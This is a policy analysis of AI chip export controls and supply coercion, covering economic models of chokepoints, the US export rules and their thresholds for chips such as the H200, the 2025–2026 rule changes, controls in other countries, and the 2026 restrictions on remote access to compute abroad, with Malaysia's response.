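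A government also needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks centered on the United States. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the legal means to demand data and exclude a country's banks. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information but had no institutions that could order them to cut off another country, so dominating the network was not enough to create a chokepoint.

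The United States has direct authority over AI chip companies such as Nvidia. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue or refuse export licences, and the foreign direct product rule extends its controls to foundries abroad. Taiwan can restrict TSMC's exports, but it probably has little freedom to use that power against the United States, because it relies on American arms and chipmaking tools.

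The theory fits chips less well than banking. A bank gains from joining the messaging network that other banks use, and a programmer gains from using Nvidia's CUDA platform for similar reasons, but a wafer doesn't become more useful when other people buy wafers. TSMC's position rests instead on scale and experience, though it may be no less durable. Drezner (2020) observes in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption by a newcomer.

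### When a threat works

A threat to withhold supply works if the target believes it and if the expected loss from a cut-off is greater than the cost of giving in. The target should also consider whether giving in will keep the supply coming. The condition can then be written as:

(p − d) × L > C

L is the target's loss from a cut-off, and C is its loss from doing what the supplier demands. The probability of a cut-off is p if the target refuses and d if it complies.

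A supplier's credible threat to cut off a country can fail if the country doubts that complying will protect its supply. Suppose a cut-off would cost the country $10 billion and the concession would cost it $3 billion. If refusing brings a 60% chance of a cut-off and complying removes the risk, complying reduces the country's expected loss from a cut-off by $6 billion, so it should comply. If it expects a 40% chance of a cut-off even after complying, the reduction is only $2 billion, which is less than the concession costs, so it should refuse.

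A supplier's own losses affect how likely it is to withhold supply. A company that refuses an order loses the sale, and a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the company. With export controls, however, the government gets any political benefit while companies bear much of the cost. Samsung, for example, lost nearly all of the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory because of a U.S. rule. A shortage also reduces the loss from refusing an order, because a manufacturer that has sold all it can make can turn one customer away and sell to the next in the queue.

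Withholding supply may hurt the supplier more later than it does at first. A customer that has lost its supply once, or expects to, has a reason to pay for an alternative that would otherwise be too expensive. If the alternative succeeds, the supplier loses both the market and its leverage.

The target's loss, L, grows for as long as it has no substitute. GAO's experts thought the main short-term danger for the military was running out of expendable items and spare parts in a crisis, and the long-term danger was losing access to advanced technology. They added that a delay can do more damage when the technology is advancing quickly. Losing the supply of AI chips is mostly a long-term danger, because chips already installed keep running after a ban. This gives the target time to look for substitutes or wait for a change of government in the supplying country.

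### Why threats work better on friends

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that C depends on who is making the demand. A government that yields to a rival gives up what was demanded and also enters the next dispute weaker, against an opponent that has learned that threats work. Friends expect few serious disputes, so the second loss is small between them. In the example above, a $3 billion concession was worth making to avoid an expected loss of $6 billion. If yielding to a rival would also cost $5 billion in later disputes, the total is $8 billion and the country should refuse, even though the threat is the same.

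A state considering sanctions hesitates to damage a friendship over a minor demand. It is readier to sanction a rival because it expects future conflict and cares more about the rival's losses. States are therefore most eager to sanction the countries that are least likely to concede.

According to Drezner, a government that controls a hub has less need of allies' help and less reason to fear that another power will supply the target. Coercion also does it less harm, so it can more easily coerce friends. He therefore expects governments with such control to attempt coercion more often, but not to succeed at a much higher rate. When he wrote, American financial sanctions had not won concessions from Iran or Venezuela, but threatening to penalize American allies in Europe for doing business with sanctioned countries had worked. By this argument, an American threat to withhold AI chips should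 win more concessions from the Netherlands or a Gulf state than from China.

The visible record of economic coercion probably makes it look less effective than it is. A target that expects to lose may give in at a private hint, before anyone announces a sanction, so the known cases include too many stubborn targets. Some of the hidden successes could be against rivals, though Drezner's theory implies that most quiet concessions come from friendly states.

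### The value of a modest alternative

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger use the comparison between complying and refusing in a formal model of economic coercion. A dominant country, the hegemon, asks a foreign company or government to do something costly, such as accepting worse terms or dropping a rival supplier. If the target refuses, the hegemon's firms will jointly stop selling it several goods. The target compares the best result it can get by complying with the best it can get by refusing and rearranging its purchases. The gap between the two is the most the hegemon can extract, and the economists treat it as the measure of the hegemon's power. Threatening to withhold several goods together can widen the gap, because a data center operator that loses both its chips and its software support has fewer ways to adapt.

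In the simplest case, the target knows that the supplier will carry out its threat to cut off supply, and the supplier knows how much it can demand before the target refuses. The supplier therefore never demands too much, the target always complies, and no cut-off takes place. Real cut-offs suggest that somebody miscalculated or that the supplier wanted something other than a concession.

The model's most useful result here is that power rises disproportionately as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. It therefore falls steeply once the target has even a modest alternative. A standard formula for a buyer with several suppliers shows why:

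cost of the input after the cut-off ÷ cost before = (1 − w)^(−1/(e − 1))

Here w is the share of the buyer's spending on the input that goes to the hegemon's firms, and e measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. If e = 5, which means fairly easy switching, the cost to a buyer that gets 99% of the input from the hegemon would rise to 3.2 times the old level. At 90% it would rise to 1.8 times, and at 50% to 1.2 times. By moving nine percentage points of its spending to other suppliers in advance, the first buyer could avoid nearly two thirds of the increase.

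The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell as much as the buyer wants at the old price. Samsung and Intel could not do this for AI chips today. In the first year of a cut-off, an alternative source with a 10% share is therefore worth much less than the formula implies, and it approaches that value only as the other suppliers expand. The spare capacity of a supplier's rivals is a better guide to a buyer's safety than their market share.

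### What happens when an input is halved

Economists often estimate the damage from a shortage with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·x^r + (1 − a)]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output and x is the quantity of the scarce input, both set to 1 before the shortage. The input's share of costs at that point is a, and the supply of all other inputs stays fixed. The ease of substitution, s, describes how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. At s = 0 they cannot replace it at all, so output falls in proportion to the scarce input.

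Let the input account for 5% of costs and halve its supply, so a = 0.05 and x = 0.5. For s = 0.5, r is −1 and the calculation is short:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) = 1 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.952

Output falls by 4.8%. In the limit s = 1, the function becomes Y = x^a = 0.5^0.05, and output falls by 3.4%. For s = 0.1, r is −9, so x^r = 2^9 = 512, and output falls by about 30%. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger cut.

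| Ease of substitution | Input falls by 10% | Input falls by 50% | Input falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.5% less output | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| s = 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31% |
| s = 0.1 | 0.8% | 30% | 86% |

The input's share of costs is 5% in every cell, but the damage varies, so cost share is a poor guide to the damage. Small cuts do little harm even when substitution is very hard, presumably because users give up their least valuable uses first. The harm from deep cuts depends almost entirely on s, which is difficult to measure before a crisis and tends to rise over time as firms redesign their products and find new suppliers.

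### Germany without Russian gas

Germany provided a test of such models in 2022. In March, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would leave German output 0.5% to 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. They used a production function like the one above. But the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, put the possible loss at up to 5% in a severe scenario, and the economist Tom Krebs estimated roughly 3% to 8%. Several industrial leaders expected a catastrophe, because a chemical plant or glassworks cannot simply switch to another energy source.

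Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and ended them around the start of September. Germany's economy avoided catastrophe, growing in 2022 as a whole and shrinking by less than 1% in 2023. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann found in 2023 that gas consumption had fallen by about a fifth while industrial production as a whole had held up well. Germany bought more gas from other countries. Some firms switched fuels, and others imported the materials that take the most gas to make, such as ammonia, instead of producing them.

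The outcome favours the lower forecasts, but it is an imperfect test of them. The cut-off came about five months later than the economists had assumed, which left a summer to fill gas storage. The winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to support households and firms. The change in output from one year to the next also doesn't measure the loss relative to a world in which the gas had kept flowing.

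The size of the shortage also mattered a great deal. Bachmann and his colleagues had considered a 30% shortfall in gas, which then made up about 1.2% of the economy's spending. With s = 0.1, the formula above gives a loss of just under 3%. For a 20% fall in gas use, which is close to what happened, the loss is only 0.8%. Making the shortage a third smaller removes about 70% of the loss, so Germany avoided much of the damage by finding that extra gas.

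A country cut off from AI chips would have a harder time finding replacements than Germany did with gas. Germany could turn to Norway for pipeline gas and to the United States for liquefied gas, but no other foundry can take over TSMC's work in a single summer. However, chips last for years, so the country could keep using the ones it already had, whereas gas is used up when it is burned. The ammonia case suggests that a country short of chips could also import the finished product by paying to use AI models that run abroad, unless the supplier restricted that as well.

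Germany kept supporting Ukraine, as Drezner's argument about rivals would predict. But it is hard to say exactly what Russia wanted in return for the gas, because officially it blamed the interruptions on faulty turbines and Western sanctions.

### Four aims of withholding

Governments withhold supplies for at least four different reasons, and a measure that suits one may defeat another.

A supplier that wants a concession has to make a clear demand and a believable promise that supply will resume. Ideally the threat is enough and deliveries never stop. If they do stop, the supplier should be able to restart them quickly, because its leverage is the offer to restart them.

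Denial is meant to leave the target without some capability, such as the computing power to train advanced military AI. It can succeed without the target believing or agreeing to anything, as long as the target ends up with less of the capability than it would otherwise have had. It fails if the target finds a good substitute. American officials have mostly justified their controls on AI chips for China as denial.

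Deterrence is meant to prevent an action before the target takes it. It depends on continued trade, since a country that has already lost its supply has less to fear from another ban. A government that relies on deterrence therefore has a reason to keep the other side dependent and to avoid cutting off supply. Some people hope that dependence on Taiwanese chips deters a war over the island, though this is disputed.

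A government may also withhold goods to show disapproval or resolve to its allies or its own voters as much as to the target. Heavy losses to that government can make the signal more convincing, because a gesture that requires little sacrifice proves little. The Kyocera case looks like an example, because the pressure came from Japanese politicians and Moran mentions no demand that the United States could have met to get the ceramics back.

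Denial and bargaining are particularly hard to combine. If China believes that Washington wants to hold back its computing power regardless of what China does, it will expect restrictions to continue after any concession. In the condition above, d is then close to p, and even a huge loss gives China little reason to comply. If Washington sells the chips in exchange for a concession on something else, it gives up part of the denial. Officials in the same government may also support a ban for different reasons, which makes it hard for the target to know what would end the ban. A ban that slows China's computing growth by a year may have succeeded as denial even if it produces no concession.

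## How do governments stop AI chips from being shipped?

To stop a shipment of AI chips, a government has to claim legal authority over the chips, require a licence to export them and then refuse it. The United States has the most developed system for doing this.

### What US law covers

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces. An item can fall under them in four main ways, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out:

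- It is in the United States, even if it is only passing through.
- It is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a minimum share of controlled American parts or software.
- It is foreign-made, but its maker used certain American technology, software or tools. This is the foreign direct product rule.

The minimum share of controlled American parts is 25% of the item's value for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran. The rules therefore cover a $1 million foreign machine with $200,000 of controlled American parts if it goes to Iran, but not if it goes to Brazil. For some chipmaking equipment bound for China there is no minimum, so a single American chip can bring a machine under the rules. BIS exempts Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries from that provision.

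Whether an item under the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, each with a code. The leading AI chips have the code 3A090, and the servers that contain them have the code 4A090. Goods not on the list need no licence for most buyers.

The Entity List names companies and other organisations that cannot receive some or all goods under the EAR without a licence, even goods that other buyers can receive without one. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any single department can keep a company on the list.

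When an exporter applies for a licence, officials begin from one of three positions. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse it, and the exporter has to persuade them otherwise. In a case-by-case review, they weigh each application individually, with no default. The departments have 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for answers from the exporter.

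A presumption of denial is close to a ban in practice, partly because few companies bother to apply. When BIS moved one group of chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review in 2026, it expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year.

### From California to Riyadh by way of Taiwan

Suppose a company in Saudi Arabia orders Nvidia H200 chips. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, partly with American machines. The finished chips fly to Riyadh without entering the United States.

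The chips contain few American parts, so the 25% test probably does not cover them, but the foreign direct product rule does. That rule covers a foreign-made item if the maker produced it directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was made from such technology. The H200 meets both conditions, the first because of Nvidia's design work and the second because of the tools in TSMC's plant. Each version of the rule also applies only to particular combinations of goods, destinations, buyers and uses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for advanced chips now covers every destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

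The H200 is on the control list under 3A090, which requires a licence for exports to Saudi Arabia's country group. The exporter must then check the buyer. If the Saudi company is not on the Entity List and has no Chinese parent, officials start from a presumption of approval, a policy BIS set in October 2023. If its parent is headquartered in China, they start from a presumption of denial.

A German buyer would need no licence. But the chips would still be subject to the EAR in Germany, so reselling them to China would require one.

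A foundry often cannot tell what a customer's chip is for, so in January 2025 BIS issued due diligence rules for foundries and packaging companies. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer is on an approved list or other evidence shows that the chip falls below the limits. The rules leave much of the enforcement to TSMC.

TSMC complies with the American rule because it needs American tools, spare parts and software, and because most of its largest customers are American. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could cut off those supplies and fine the company, but it does not control Taiwan's airports, and a Taiwanese court would not normally enforce an American regulation. The rule is therefore most effective against firms that depend on the United States, and it would probably become less effective if foundries could run without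 American equipment.

### Measuring a chip for the law

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. The calculation multiplies by the number of bits so that a company can't make a chip look twice as fast by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. If the results differ between number lengths, the highest counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for the H200, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the legal measure excludes that speedup.

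The table applies the formula to the makers' published specifications. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
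| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The main threshold for US export controls is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, just below the A100's. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with less than half the A100's TPP but twice its memory bandwidth, which made it better for inference than would be expected from its TPP. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

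### Three rounds of controls

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them on its control list and required licences to send them to China. It added two foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. It also restricted Americans from helping to develop or make certain advanced chips in China. The chip controls covered a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then legally sold China the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections.

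BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. It also added a test of performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining many small chips that each fell below it. The licence requirement now covered dozens of countries besides China, because Chinese buyers might obtain chips through them, and it also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

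The December 2024 round targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. BIS placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment, and wrote new foreign direct product rules for the equipment. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) counts 140 additions to the Entity List in the same package. BIS also confirmed that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews its licence, needs the same permission as the program. A supplier of chip design software may therefore have to refuse a renewal to a customer who installed the software years ago.

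BIS announced this package on December 2, but companies did not have to comply with the memory controls until December 31. Samsung made its large shipment of memory to China between those dates. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had already rejected requests for longer notice on the grounds that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### The rule for the whole world

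In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country was in.

Companies in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have received chips without individual licences. BIS would still have presumed denial for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. For everyone else, it would have presumed approval until a country reached its allocation and denial after that. The basic allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Small orders would not have counted towards it, and approved data center operators could have received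 more. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

Many of the countries in the middle group were American allies or had close ties to the United States, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, so France and Germany could have bought freely while Poland and Portugal would have faced limits. The European Commission objected that this divided the EU's single market and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia argued that the limits would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

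Biden officials had reportedly consulted the incoming Trump team, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). But on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced it would not enforce it. The agency said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

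The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not always tell which parts still mattered. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain in May 2026 that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, because that requirement predated the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. It kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule.

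The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced, but it showed most governments that the US government could put a quota on their chip imports with four months' notice, which gave them a reason to worry about their supply.

### The January 2026 rule for China

On January 15, 2026, after a political bargain over sales of the H20 and H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its export license policy on some chips for China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X's TPP is only 80 below the limit, so BIS probably chose the limit to fit that chip. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

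The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify or supply all of the following:

- the chip's specifications and the number of units it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States
- that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips, and will not divert foundry capacity that could have served US users
- that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay within 50% of US shipments
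- that no military, intelligence or weapons user, and no company on the Entity List, will receive the chips or use them remotely
- the recipient's procedures for checking its customers
- a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
- if the recipient rents out computing, that it will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission
- the physical security at the site
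- that an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States

BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition. It can also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, and that laboratory's clients then can't use the case-by-case route until they find another laboratory. This gives BIS a quick way to pause sales without changing the rule.

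The 50% cap compares TPP, and it counts everything since the product first went on sale in the United States:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Suppose US customers have received 600,000 H200s. Their total TPP is 600,000 × 15,832, or about 9.5 billion. The cap is half of that, about 4.75 billion, which is equivalent to 300,000 H200s. If China has already received 100,000, licences could cover another 200,000. Because the comparison is between shipments of the same product, the TPP per chip cancels out and the cap is half the number of units.

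Each product has its own cap, and the rule sets no overall limit on compute. If US customers had also received 100,000 MI325X chips, China could get 50,000 of those as well, and the two allowances together would equal about 366,000 H100e. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero because it has no US sales. When US customers move on to newer models, the cap for the older one stops growing.

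The certification about foundry capacity may limit exports more than the cap does. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so it could often use the same capacity for either. While US customers are waiting for Blackwell chips, an exporter would struggle to certify that making a new batch of H200s for China takes no capacity from their orders. It could more easily certify chips it already has in stock.

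The new policy covers only exports from the United States. A presumption of denial still applies to H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, so the exporter has to bring them to the United States for testing first. The same presumption applies to Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese cloud company could apply for H200s for a data center in Shanghai but should expect a refusal for one in Frankfurt.

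### The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and China

The Netherlands matters because of ASML's lithography machines. European Union law provides a common list of controlled goods and lets member states add others for reasons of public security. In 2023 the Dutch minister for foreign trade used that power to require licences for some of ASML's advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology than EUV. The ministry decides on applications and can withdraw licences it has granted. Around the end of 2023, it partly withdrew one held by ASML.

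Dutch and American controls on lithography machines overlap. US law applies to certain machines if they contain controlled American content and will help make advanced chips, unless the country they come from controls them itself. When the Dutch government extended its controls to two more ASML models in September 2024, it took over decisions that the US government had been making.

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the licences, and the Cabinet approves changes to the main list. In 2023 Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls. The measure required individual licences for all destinations except 42 friendly countries and territories, but did not name China.

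Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for "strategic high-tech commodities". The Ministry of Economic Affairs decides which goods and buyers the controls cover, and it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted entities in June 2025. In principle, Taiwan has the most direct power over AI chips of any government, because nearly all of them are shipped from its territory.

China supplies few advanced chips to others, so its power lies mostly in minerals. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets the Ministry of Commerce require licences for listed goods and, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted goods. In October 2025 the ministry announced its own version of the American rules on foreign-made goods, but suspended it before it took effect. A product made abroad would have needed a Chinese licence if certain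 Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, compared with 25% under the American rules. The ministry said it would review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case.

### How fast governments can act and reverse

US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments, so BIS can put a rule into force the day it publishes it. BIS announced two new foreign direct product rules within 24 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. BIS can act even faster by sending a letter to a single company. It used one to stop Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022, about six weeks before it published the general rule.

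The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally leads on US chip export controls, but other parts of the government can take over. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A foreign government trying to predict US policy may therefore learn little from BIS.

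| Government | Who decides | Examples of acting | Examples of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS with other departments and the White House | One day (Russia, 2022) | Six weeks to suspend a rule on affiliates of listed companies (2025); 22 months to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Netherlands | Minister for foreign trade | One day (2024); two months (2023) | The minister can amend the order or grant a licence |
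| Japan | METI and the Cabinet | Three days (chemicals for South Korea, 2019); almost four months (equipment, 2023) | Nearly four years (chemicals for South Korea) |
| Taiwan | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Two months' notice (chips for South Africa, 2025) | Two days (the same measure) |
| China | Ministry of Commerce, with the State Council for some measures | The same day (rare earths, April 2025) | About a month (the October 2025 rules) |

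The American affiliates rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. BIS published it on September 30, 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10. Both this rule and China's October rules were put on hold within weeks because the two governments had reached a truce.

Governments seem able to lift restrictions almost as fast as they impose them when they want to, and the long delays in the table reflect politics more than procedure. The Entity List is an exception because removals require a unanimous vote. Deliveries can take much longer to restore than legal permission. An exporter that gave up its foundry slots during a ban has to rejoin the queue, and a new batch of chips then takes about four months to make.

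## Can a supplier cut off compute that is rented or already installed abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia H200 could legally rent one in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). American controls therefore restricted who could receive a chip but placed few limits on who could use it, until two BIS documents from 2026 changed that.

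### The guidance of May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that exporters had needed licences since November 2023 to supply leading AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The guidance did not affect Chinese companies that rented chips from Malaysian or American operators.

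However, the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using or servicing chips that were already installed, "until further notice from BIS". They needed this reassurance because US law forbids anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally. Running chips that had reached a data center in breach of the 2023 requirement could therefore be an offence. BIS chose not to act on this, but it kept the option of doing so later.

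### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19 restricts rented compute by controlling exports of the chips that provide it. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad in some cases. The requirement applies if the exporter knows the data center will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. Officials review applications case by case. A German cloud company can still buy H200s for German customers without a licence, but not for a large Chinese customer.

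The rule also covers chips that left the factory years ago. If a data center later starts serving such customers, its owner or operator must get a licence. This is because US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the performance measure used in US export rules. In H200s, that is:

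12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is equivalent to about 95 servers with eight H200s each. For the newer B200, it is about 333 chips, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A large data center holds tens of thousands of chips, so the rule will cover most serious rentals. Customers can still do useful work below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. A cluster of H200s just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months, though training one of today's leading models would take far longer.

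The threshold also applies to linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites that each gave Chinese customers 300 H200s would need a licence if they were linked, because together they would provide 900, but not if they were run separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' compute separate from the rest.

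BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. A Chinese retailer or social media company can go on renting chips for that purpose. But the same chips can train a language model overnight, so enforcing the exemption's limits depends on how well the operator knows what its customers are running.

Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one will "face future export restrictions". Because this threat mainly affects future purchases, it gives an operator that expects to buy new chips every year a strong reason to drop a Chinese customer, but matters less to one that has finished buying.

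The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion to forbidden users. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments, monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, more easily than a Malaysian company can. This advantage for American operators increases the share of compute in these countries that Washington can reach through American companies.

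The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned governments that it will look for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system among the possible consequences. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the five.

### Legal disputes over the rule

Lawyers disagree about how far the rule affects past deployments as well as future ones. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If those deployments were lawful, their operators only have to meet a new requirement, but otherwise the operators may have broken the law for years, and the ban on using illegally exported items could apply to the chips they are running now.

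Operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, on which many of them presumably relied. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, and operators can argue that this would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it. In June, two members of Congress proposed a milder Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the two members argued that existing controls restricted chip sales but did not adequately address remote access. BIS can answer that its new rule regulates the export and transfer of chips, which the law has always allowed it to do.

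A court may not settle the matter soon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual grounds for judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. For now, the argument will take place mostly in public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027, and in individual licence applications.

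### How Malaysia and its data centers responded

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion).

On November 12, a week before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country was considering a law to let the government monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After Washington announced the rule, he said that operators should comply. He also asked the United States for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once he had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged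 re-exports* (2026).

The United States then added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities to its Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. One of them, Speedmatrix, had reportedly operated Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The Entity List mainly restricts the supply of goods, but Malaysia's trade ministry also arranged for data center operators to be told not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services.

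On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States, but not one that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports his explanation that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. His refusal concerns factories more than data centers, and it does little to weaken the November rule, because BIS requires exporters and operators to get a licence and does not need Malaysia's consent.

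Investors reacted quickly, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant who said that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. An anonymous former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never be built, because operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. His estimate is a guess, and some operators may find other tenants while AI compute is scarce.

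### What a vendor can stop without touching the chip

A country that owns its chips is better protected than a tenant renting compute in Johor, but its vendors can still withdraw their services. Losing some of these services would have an effect much sooner than losing others.

| What the vendor withdraws | What happens | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The user loses the compute, and perhaps access to stored data | Within minutes |
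| Software licence | Some programs stop or slow down; others keep working | At once, or when the licence expires |
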